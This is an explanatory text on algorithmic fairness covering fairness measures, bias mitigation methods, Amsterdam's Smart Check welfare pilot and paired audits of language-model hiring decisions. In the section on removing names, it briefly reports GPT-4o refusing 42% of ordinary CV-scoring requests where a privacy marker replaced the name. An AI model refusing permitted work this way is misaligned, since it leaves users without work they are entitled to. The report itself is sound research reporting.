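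Comparing the harms of different errors doesn't fully settle which cut-off to use. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Judges who accept different estimates will want different cut-offs. The same mistake can also hurt one group more than another, as when an unaffordable bail keeps a poor defendant in jail. But judges can support their choices with reasons and evidence, which they could not do for a mere preference.

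Coming close to satisfying the measures may be enough in practice, and models can do this when the groups' base rates are similar. If 45% of B's applicants were qualified instead of 20%, the same true-positive rate and precision would give B a false-positive rate of 16%, against 20% in A, a gap few people would object to. At the original 20%, the gap is 15 points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Smola and Smola reach a similar conclusion about approximately fair features, the inputs from which a model predicts. The more the base rates differ, the more fairness a developer must give up for the same predictive power.

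The base rates can also be challenged. Erman, Furendal and Möller, in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, stress that the conflict depends on unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, and that neither is a law of nature. The 51% and 39% in Broward County are arrest rates, which depend on policing as well as crime. "Qualified" may mean only that past assessors approved of people with similar CVs. If those assessors undervalued people in B, the true base rates could be closer than the recorded ones, and a screen with equal true-positive rates in the records would miss qualified people in B whom the records mislabel as unqualified.

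Accurate base rates can still reflect injustice. If group membership influenced the recorded outcome, Kusner and colleagues would instead predict a substitute built from factors that group membership did not cause. The substitute has the same base rate in both groups, so the conflict no longer arises, but this solution depends on the quality of the causal model behind it. A predictive model can also change base rates. If members of B expect rejection, fewer of them may train for the job. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses such responses and states that they leave the impossibility results intact. *What’s Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?* (2024) argues that societies can make fairness possible over time by working collectively to remove the inequalities that affect such decisions.

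An employer cannot wait for that, and editing the records is no substitute. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The result looked fair on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. So somebody does have to choose between measures. A developer who reports only one measure has made that choice, often without giving a reason.

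### Equality at everyone's expense

Each group measure is satisfied when two numbers are equal, and a developer can make them equal by lowering the higher one. Suppose the employer selects only 200 people from A and keeps precision at 80%. Selection rates are then 20% in both groups and precision is still equal, so the screen satisfies two measures. But it also turns away 240 more qualified people from A without benefiting anyone in B.

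*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this *levelling down* and argues that many fairness methods do it by default. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters in distributing goods. The objection applies only to losses that help nobody. If the 300 places taken from A went to applicants from B, the employer would be redistributing jobs, which raises other questions. The objection is strongest in medicine, because missing more cancers in one group does not help find cancers in another.

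One argument for strict equality is that a company that may not serve A well until it serves B equally well has a reason to improve its data on B. Hardt and colleagues intended this incentive, but it only works if the company can get better data, and patients in the better-served group receive worse service in the meantime. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to justify that harm. They propose setting a minimum for every group instead, such as requiring the screen to find at least 80% of the qualified people in each. If the employer later found a way to identify 90% in A alone, the screen would still meet the minimum but would violate a rule requiring equal true-positive rates. However, a minimum allows gaps between groups that exceed it, and someone still has to decide how high to set it.

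### Small and overlapping groups

Every applicant belongs to many groups at once, and a model can be fair to each group separately but unfair to people in a particular combination of groups. Suppose that half the qualified applicants in A and half of those in B are women. The screen could find 72% of the qualified men and 88% of the qualified women in A, and 100% of the men and 60% of the women in B. The true-positive rate would then be exactly 80% for A, for B, for men and for women, and only a check on women in B would reveal that the screen misses two in five of them. Kearns and colleagues showed in 2018 that checks on a few subgroups can miss unfairness in others. Hu similarly argues, against Hedden, that an imperfect score that is calibrated for Black and white people, or for men and women, will not be calibrated for every group to which those people belong.

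Checking every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, more than there are applicants in B. Chance differences also grow as groups shrink. A true-positive rate of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points when measured on 200 qualified people, but about 18 points when measured on 20. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a fixed threshold for an acceptable gap therefore raises false alarms about small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. The paper instead uses statistical tests suited to each group's size, and calculates the smallest disparity that the data could reveal. For the hundred qualified women in B, a rate of 60% is clear evidence of a problem. If there were only ten and the screen found six, that would be weak evidence, since a screen that really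 finds 80% of qualified people would find six or fewer about one time in eight.

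## Bias mitigation in data, training and outputs

*Bias mitigation* is a change to data, training, outputs or instructions meant to reduce a measured bias. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, divides the methods for conventional models into those that act before, during and after training. An organisation can use only the methods that apply to the stages it controls. For example, a bank that buys a finished loan model cannot retrain it, but it can change the cut-off score for approving loans.

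### Before training

The earliest fix is to change what the model predicts. The health-risk algorithm lost most of its measured bias when its target included illness as well as cost. This fix requires someone to notice that the target is wrong and to have data for a better one.

Collecting missing data helps when the fault is in the sample. A lender cannot tell from its existing records whether its refusals were right, but it can approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. Some of them will default, and the lender will lose money on those loans.

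*Reweighting* keeps the records as they are but makes some of them count more than others in training. Each record gets a weight that depends on its group g and its label y:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y).

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would make up if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is the share it actually makes up. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the 2,000 applicants, and 700 applicants in total (35%) are qualified.

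| Applicants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified, group A | 500 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.25 = 0.7 | 350 |
| Unqualified, group A | 500 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.25 = 1.3 | 650 |
| Qualified, group B | 200 | 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.10 = 1.75 | 350 |
| Unqualified, group B | 800 | 0.5 × 0.65 / 0.40 = 0.8125 | 650 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 35%, so a model trained on the weighted records can no longer gain accuracy from group membership alone. That doesn't guarantee equal selection rates, because group and qualification may still be linked among applicants with a particular degree or job history, and next year's applicants won't be weighted. Reweighting also doesn't correct individual labels. If past assessors wrongly marked a woman in B as unqualified, the model still learns from her record that people like her are unqualified, but the record has a weight of 0.8125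 instead of 1.

### Deleting the protected attribute

Removing race or sex from the data may do little to make a model fairer, because other columns carry much of the same information. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Adult, a widely used dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. Adult labels 31% of men and 11% of women as having a high income, and a model trained on it tends to favour men. Earlier work cited in the paper found about the same unfairness after removing the protected attribute. Occupation, working hours and marital status can together indicate a person's sex fairly well, though none does alone.

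Deleting the attribute can even do harm, as in the car insurance example, where adding race to the inputs removed an overcharge that the colour of the car had caused. Without the attribute in the records, a developer also cannot compute the weights above or measure whether any other repair worked. An organisation can keep the attribute for testing and withhold it from the model, but it still has to deal with the proxies.

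A model can select men and women at the same rate and still rely on proxies for gender. For example, it might lower women's scores for career breaks and raise them for their choice of degree, so that the two effects cancel out. Ferrara describes a test for this. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently.

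### During training

A developer can add a fairness penalty to the training objective. In simplified form, training then minimises

error rate + λ × |selection rate in A − selection rate in B|,

where the developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty. The hiring screen misjudges 280 of the 2,000 applicants, an error rate of 14%, and has a gap of 30 percentage points. The levelled-down screen, which selects only 200 people from A, has no gap but misjudges 460 applicants, or 23%. With λ at 0.2, the totals are 20 and 23, and the original screen wins. With λ at 0.4, they are 26 and 23, and the levelled-down screen wins. The formula rewards a smaller gap however it comes about, so a developer who uses a penalty has to check afterwards who gained and who lost. A constraint works similarly but sets a limit, such as a gap of at most five points, and minimises errors within it.

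*Adversarial training* uses a second model, the adversary, to predict each applicant's group from the first model's output. In the hiring screen, an adversary that predicts A for everyone selected and B for everyone rejected is correct for 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants, or 65%. Developers train the first model to predict qualifications accurately while making the adversary less accurate. If this fully succeeds, selection rates are equal and the adversary does no better than chance. Developers can also give the adversary each applicant's true qualification status. The first model's decisions must then reveal nothing about group membership beyond what qualification already reveals, which pushes the model towards equalized odds.

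### After training

The simplest change to a finished model is to give each group its own cut-off. Suppose the employer still wants 700 people and selects the top 35% of each group, so that selection rates are equal. B has only 200 qualified applicants for its 350 places, so at most 57% of those selected from B can be qualified. Even a perfect ranking would turn away 150 qualified people from A and select 150 unqualified people from B. If the records understate how many people in B are qualified, fewer of those selected from B are actually unqualified. Separate cut-offs also use the protected attribute in every decision, which may be unlawful.

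Other methods change individual decisions. One reverses uncertain decisions near the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. Another randomly changes some decisions, with probabilities calculated to achieve equalized odds. The hiring screen fails equalized odds because its false-positive rates are unequal. If the employer has only the screen's decisions and no scores, the most accurate way to meet the standard is to randomly reject 4% of the people selected from B and accept 16% of those rejected from B. This raises the total number of mistakes from 280 to 400. Decisions about A stay the same, while the random changes make the screen perform as poorly on B as it does on A.

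### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A developer may not need to give up any accuracy to reduce disparity. Two models can be right equally often but disagree about particular people, which is called *model multiplicity*. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that practitioners can often build many equally accurate models and choose the one with the smallest disparity. To produce different models, they can vary the features, the type of model, its settings or the random seed used in training.

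Suppose a second hiring screen selects 440 people from A, 370 of them qualified, and 240 from B, 180 of them qualified. It makes 280 mistakes, the same number as the original, but reduces the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 20. However, its true-positive rates are 74% for A and 90% for B, while the original's were 80% for both. The second screen is less discriminatory by one measure and more so by another, so the search, like any other method, requires choosing a measure.

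*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer can almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than its first one, although finding the least discriminatory model is hard. This assumes that the first model has not reached the best accuracy the data allow, which is nearly always true in practice. If a developer compares hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups on the test data, that result will be partly due to luck, so the developer should measure the gap again on data not used to choose the model.

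### How often mitigation works

Chen and colleagues tested 17 bias mitigation methods on eight prediction tasks from five datasets, using 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness. The methods significantly reduced performance in 53% of scenarios and significantly improved fairness in only 46%. In a quarter of scenarios, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best everywhere, and the most successful one beat the others in 30% of cases. The datasets are standard and public, some are small and old, and the percentages count combinations of method, task and measure rather than products in use. The results therefore can't predict how likely a method is to work at a particular hospital or bank, but they do show that using an established method is poor evidence that a model has become fairer.

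These studies count a prediction as wrong when it differs from the recorded label. If the labels are biased, a model adjusted to reduce bias can lose measured accuracy because it is right about people whose labels are wrong. When the labels are correct, a drop in accuracy means the model makes more mistakes, which affect identifiable people.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight bias mitigation methods affect advantaged and disadvantaged groups, using 44 tasks built from tables of personal records. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. Both changes tended to be larger when fairness improved more. This pattern is redistribution, unlike the levelling down that earlier studies had found in image and language tasks.

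The same study also applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group, leaving decisions about everyone else unchanged. That group still gained, overall accuracy stayed about the same, and the share of all people selected rose by an average of only 0.01. A bank that can make a few more loans could do this, but an employer with 700 places cannot, because every extra person selected from B takes a place from somebody else.

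*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that, across seven image datasets, a carefully tuned model with no fairness method often matched or beat the specialised ones. Training on randomly altered copies of the images, a general technique, improved both fairness and accuracy on several of the datasets. A claim that a fairness method works should therefore include a comparison with a model that has no such method and was tuned with the same effort.

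### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check project was an unusually thorough test of bias mitigation. In 2019 the city began designing the model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share that found errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

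The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality, age and postal code. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that analysed the model with the city's cooperation, identified two weaknesses in the training data. The label "investigation worthy" was open to interpretation, and more than half of the training cases carried it, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

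The city also consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and the Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients. The first two approved the project, but the council did not. The council's objections led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

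The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city chose to measure fairness by the number of people wrongly flagged in each group as a share of everyone in that group, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports published several measures for the original model.

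| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false-positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. However, flags were more often justified for non-Dutch applicants, at least according to the staff who checked them. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task, and found that they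 were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

Amsterdam reweighted its training data, using the same logic as in the hiring example. Among the cases worth investigating, the city gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the other cases. It corrected only for nationality. After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants in the test data at almost the same rate, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

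The repair substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken. The original model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and they fared even worse after the repair. The city had not examined parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned that correcting for nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women.

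In mid-2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot failed on both of its main criteria. The model flagged more people than the old process and was no better at finding cases worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals.

A plausible explanation for the excess of flags is that half the training cases deserved investigation, which would make the model flag too many people in a population where few do. A higher cut-off could have fixed that. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part in a pilot of this size. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher among women would be a difference of about three percentage points. Chance alone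 would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirteen. The analysis also has limits, because privacy law kept the individual records from the journalists, and the city, which ran their tests for them, could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a model with enormous bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about another year of tests. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

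Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that returning to the old process was also a decision, and that it too involved bias. He is right that cancelling the model wasn't neutral, but the pilot gave no sign that the model was better than the caseworkers. De Zwart asked instead why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but never apply. Hilde Weerts, in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, similarly argues for addressing the causes of discrimination rather than adding optimisation afterwards, and suggests that preventing fraud may be a better aim than detecting it.

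### Filtering and post-training in language models

Developers can't reweight a language model's training text by group and label, because most of the text isn't marked with either. They can instead remove abusive pages or add text from and about neglected groups. A crude filter that removes every page containing a slur also removes pages where the people the slur targets discuss it. Developers can also train on altered copies of sentences, so that "he is a nurse" appears as often as "she is a nurse".

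Post-training can reward a model for fair answers and penalise stereotypes. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher, 2026) reports that training on human feedback has made models less toxic but has not changed their scores in prominent evaluations of social identity bias. Post-training may also overcorrect. Several studies have found that recent models favour women over men with identical CVs, and some researchers suspect that post-training against older prejudices is responsible, though nobody has yet isolated it as the cause. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that the direction of hiring bias differed between model generations.

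### Fairness instructions in the prompt

Most companies that use a language model cannot retrain it, so they instruct it to ignore race and gender. Early experiments suggested that this was enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked in more realistic hiring tasks. They gave models real IT CVs, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

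With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added details such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11% in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6% to 9%. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and it persisted after the researchers removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

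Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning did not help detect the gap. In one test, changing the candidate's apparent group reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 CVs, and its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested whether two instructions reduced gender bias in older models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One asked the model for reasons, and the other told it to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by judging all candidates fairly. The researchers added names or pronouns that signalled gender to 120 CVs, then asked the models how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Across all models, women were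 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with identical CVs, yet most models offered women less money. Neither instruction reduced bias consistently, and asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

However, the study's bias score is based on p-values, which measure how surprising a gap would be if there were no real difference, not how large the gap is. With thousands of answers, an instruction could halve a gap and barely change the score.

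In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 CVs in Japanese format, each under 12 male and 12 female names, and asked for scores from 1 to 10. The 43,200 requests covered three conditions: no safeguard, an instruction to ignore name and gender completely, and automatic removal of the name. Without a safeguard, CVs with female names scored 0.162 points higher than those with male names. The instruction reduced the gap by an estimated 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant. Removing the name reduced it by 0.135 points, or about 83%.

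That last result is less impressive than it looks, because the male and female versions differed only in the name. Once the name was removed, the model received identical texts, so any remaining gap was noise. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy marker replaced the name, a problem the filter introduced.

CVs can contain clues to ethnicity and gender even without names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 CVs without names and added languages, hobbies, activities and voluntary work typical of four ethnic groups and two genders in Singapore. The tested models could identify ethnicity almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash's score for identifying ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across 18 models, the results tended to favour CVs with clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian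 men. Asking for an explanation did not reliably reduce the disparity and sometimes increased it.

Filtering names out of CVs leaves in place descriptive words that can also bias a model's salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for male versions of the same CV. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

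An employer could also remove languages and hobbies, but a language may be a qualification for the job. These experiments used models older than the strongest of late 2026, so the sizes of the gaps may be different in newer models. The more useful finding for an employer is that an instruction that works in one prompt can fail after a small change to the prompt. The employer therefore has to test the exact prompt it uses, and retest it after every change.

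### Editing a model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried a repair inside the model. As a language model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and some concepts correspond to a consistent direction in them. The researchers ran a separate set of artificial examples through each model and averaged the activations for white and for Black people. They took the difference between the averages, scaled each number by how much it normally varies, and so obtained a direction u for race. They did the same for gender. The value b is halfway between the two groups' averages along that direction. While the model reads a CV, the edit replaces each activation v with

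v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u. If white candidates average 4 on this scale and Black candidates average 2, the edit sets everyone to 3 and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It makes this change for both race and gender, at every word and every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5% in every test, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black or a mostly white university, although the researchers had found the directions without such examples. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit that set the value to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

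This is the strongest result for any of the language-model methods here, but the experiments compared only Black with white candidates and male with female candidates, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Editing also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model over the internet must rely on the developer to edit it.

A repair for one group can also disturb others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four techniques on ten small models, including instructions and edits that remove a bias direction entirely. Their test, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated sentence to follow a given one. It measures how often the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite (S, ideally 50%) and how often it prefers a sensible continuation to the unrelated one (L,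 ideally 100%). The combined score is

L × min(S, 100 − S)/50.

A model with L = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a repair brings S to a perfect 50 but lowers L to 70, the score drops to 70, because the model has become less biased mainly by becoming less coherent. Chand and colleagues found that reducing one kind of bias, such as gender bias, frequently worsened others, such as religious or racial bias, or made the model less coherent. Preferences between sentences are very different from hiring decisions, so this does not refute the hiring result, but a developer who repairs gender bias should measure the other kinds again.

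### When identity is relevant

All these methods try to make group membership matter less. Dunivin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong aim for a system that must interpret social situations. For example, a parent might ask a chatbot about a child's behaviour. Boys and girls may express distress differently, and teachers and clinicians may read the same behaviour differently, so girls with autism or attention disorders are more easily overlooked. A model that ignores gender can repeat that mistake while appearing neutral. They propose "bias negotiation", in which a model considers whether identity is relevant, states its assumptions, asks for missing context and invites correction.

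Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) based a test on a similar objection in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. Its 16,000 questions include some whose right answer depends on the group, such as questions about the US military draft, which applies only to men. Tests of ten models showed that recognising such differences is a separate ability from avoiding bias, and that existing mitigation methods may make models worse at recognising them.

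Defenders of mitigation can reply that screening job applicants differs from giving general advice. A candidate's race should not affect an interview decision, so suppressing that information removes nothing an employer is entitled to use. Karvonen and Marks say that their edit aims to neutralise the influence of race and gender on particular decisions, without necessarily erasing the model's concepts of them. A developer could switch it on for screening CVs and off for medical questions. Dunivin and colleagues present negotiation as a complement to mitigation, which they credit with making harms measurable and systems comparable. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with chatbots. These show that models can discuss identity thoughtfully and sometimes inconsistently, but do not show that such discussion leads to fairer decisions.

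The reply is convincing for a single, well-defined decision but weaker for an assistant that does many jobs in one conversation. A recruiter might ask the same model to rank candidates and then to advise on parental leave or disability adjustments, where ignoring the person's circumstances would be a mistake. MMLU would not reveal this damage, since a model can keep its score on general knowledge while wrongly giving a man and a woman the same answer about the draft.

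## Tests for discrimination and what a clean result shows

A paired test gives a model two versions of the same input that differ only in a cue to group membership, such as a name, and compares the answers. If a hiring model would interview Greg but rejects Jamal with the same CV, the name may be the reason. One pair is weak evidence, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Testers therefore run hundreds or thousands of pairs and count how often the decision changes in each group's favour.

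Fairness measures, by contrast, usually compare real applicants, who differ in more than their names. The hiring screen in the earlier example selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B, but those rates don't show whether it treated two equally qualified people alike. A paired test does, because the tester keeps everything else in the application the same. An organisation needs both kinds of evidence, because a paired test misses discrimination that works through other facts. The health-risk algorithm, for example, would have passed a paired test because race was not one of its inputs.

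### Experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, adapted a method that researchers had used mainly in the United Kingdom since about 1970. They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious CVs, and randomly gave each CV a distinctively white or distinctively Black name. They took the names from birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people don't perceive that way.

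In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Surveys of real workers can't establish the effect of a name, because employers see things about applicants that researchers don't, and those things could explain a gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback isn't a job offer, that some employers may overlook the name, and that many Black applicants don't have a distinctively Black name.

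For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Other details, such as schools and past jobs, also differed within a pair, but the researchers assigned them at random so that they would balance out. About 24% of applicants heard back, and distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

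On average, the companies contacted men and women equally often, but some favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore hide opposite biases. A model that favours men for some jobs and women for others could also show no average gap.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues applied this design to language models. They prompted each of 14 models to act as an HR manager, read a real US job posting and one candidate's profile, and answer yes or no on whether to offer the candidate a phone interview. They wrote four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 postings and gave all 24,024 pairs to every model. The two profiles in a pair differed only in the candidate's name.

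For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, 953 pairs had a yes for the white name only and 443 had a yes for the Black name only. In every other pair, both candidates got the same answer, so the gap in callback rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If the model had no overall preference, each of the 1,396 changed decisions would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

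χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 one time in twenty, and a value as high as 186 almost never. The same calculation gives very different results for other models.

| Model | Yes for white name only | Yes for Black name only | Gap in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 favouring white names | 186 |
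| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 favouring Black names | 143 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | 0.16 favouring Black names | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | 543 | 792 | 1.04 favouring Black names | 46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 favouring Black names | 0.6 |

All 13 later models leaned towards Black names. The gap was too small to distinguish from zero in four of them, and it would lose significance in two more after a correction for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023, so the study can't show that models of that generation all favoured white names.

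GPT-oss-120b has almost no gap between groups, yet changing the name changed its decision in 12% of pairs, twice the share for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its answers may vary from run to run, or individual names may affect them in ways that cancel out within each group. Running identical profiles twice would help distinguish these explanations.

The gender tests, which used 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models, gave similar results. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, ten later models favoured women, and two had no detectable gap. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku. That model called back only about a quarter of candidates, so it selected men at roughly four fifths of the rate for women, which is borderline under the four-fifths rule.

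### A null result and its limits

A finding of no difference needs more support than a finding of bias, because a weak test can show no difference even when bias exists. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, give unusually full support for their finding of no difference. They tested whether the form of a question changes the bias. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side.

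Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 profiles in each field and put 40 names on each profile. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four. The experiment took 40,726 requests, including further checks.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four demographic contrasts in three fields and three formats. Even if the models had no bias, about two of the 36 tests would look significant at the usual 5% threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the differences was significant. The reversal did not appear either.

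The researchers planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check whether their method could detect bias. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 at 0.48 and one of 0.25 at 0.19. It could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero.

They also calculated detection floors. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists, and the *detection floor* is the smallest difference it would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. The floor depends on the standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in an estimate:

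detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. For the estimate to be significant four times in five, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.8 in total. The standard error for hiring rankings was 0.090 of a place, so the smallest difference they could detect that often was about 0.25 of a place. The largest penalty in the charitable-aid study was 0.067 of a place, so the first round of rankings would probably not have detected it.

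An *equivalence test* requires evidence that there is no important difference. The tester sets a margin and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 of a place and collected 12,000 more candidate placements for hiring, which cut the standard error to 0.027. The combined estimate was 0.008, with an interval from about −0.036 to 0.052, so they could rule out an average penalty of the published size in hiring. In lending and triage, the detection floors were 0.132 and 0.232, so a penalty of the published size could go undetected. The researchers decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result somewhat weaker than one from a test planned from the start.

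The order of the list mattered about as much as race or gender. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic difference was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too uncertain to say that position mattered more. A tester who always listed the white candidate first could mistake an effect of position for racial bias.

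### Where the two studies agree and differ

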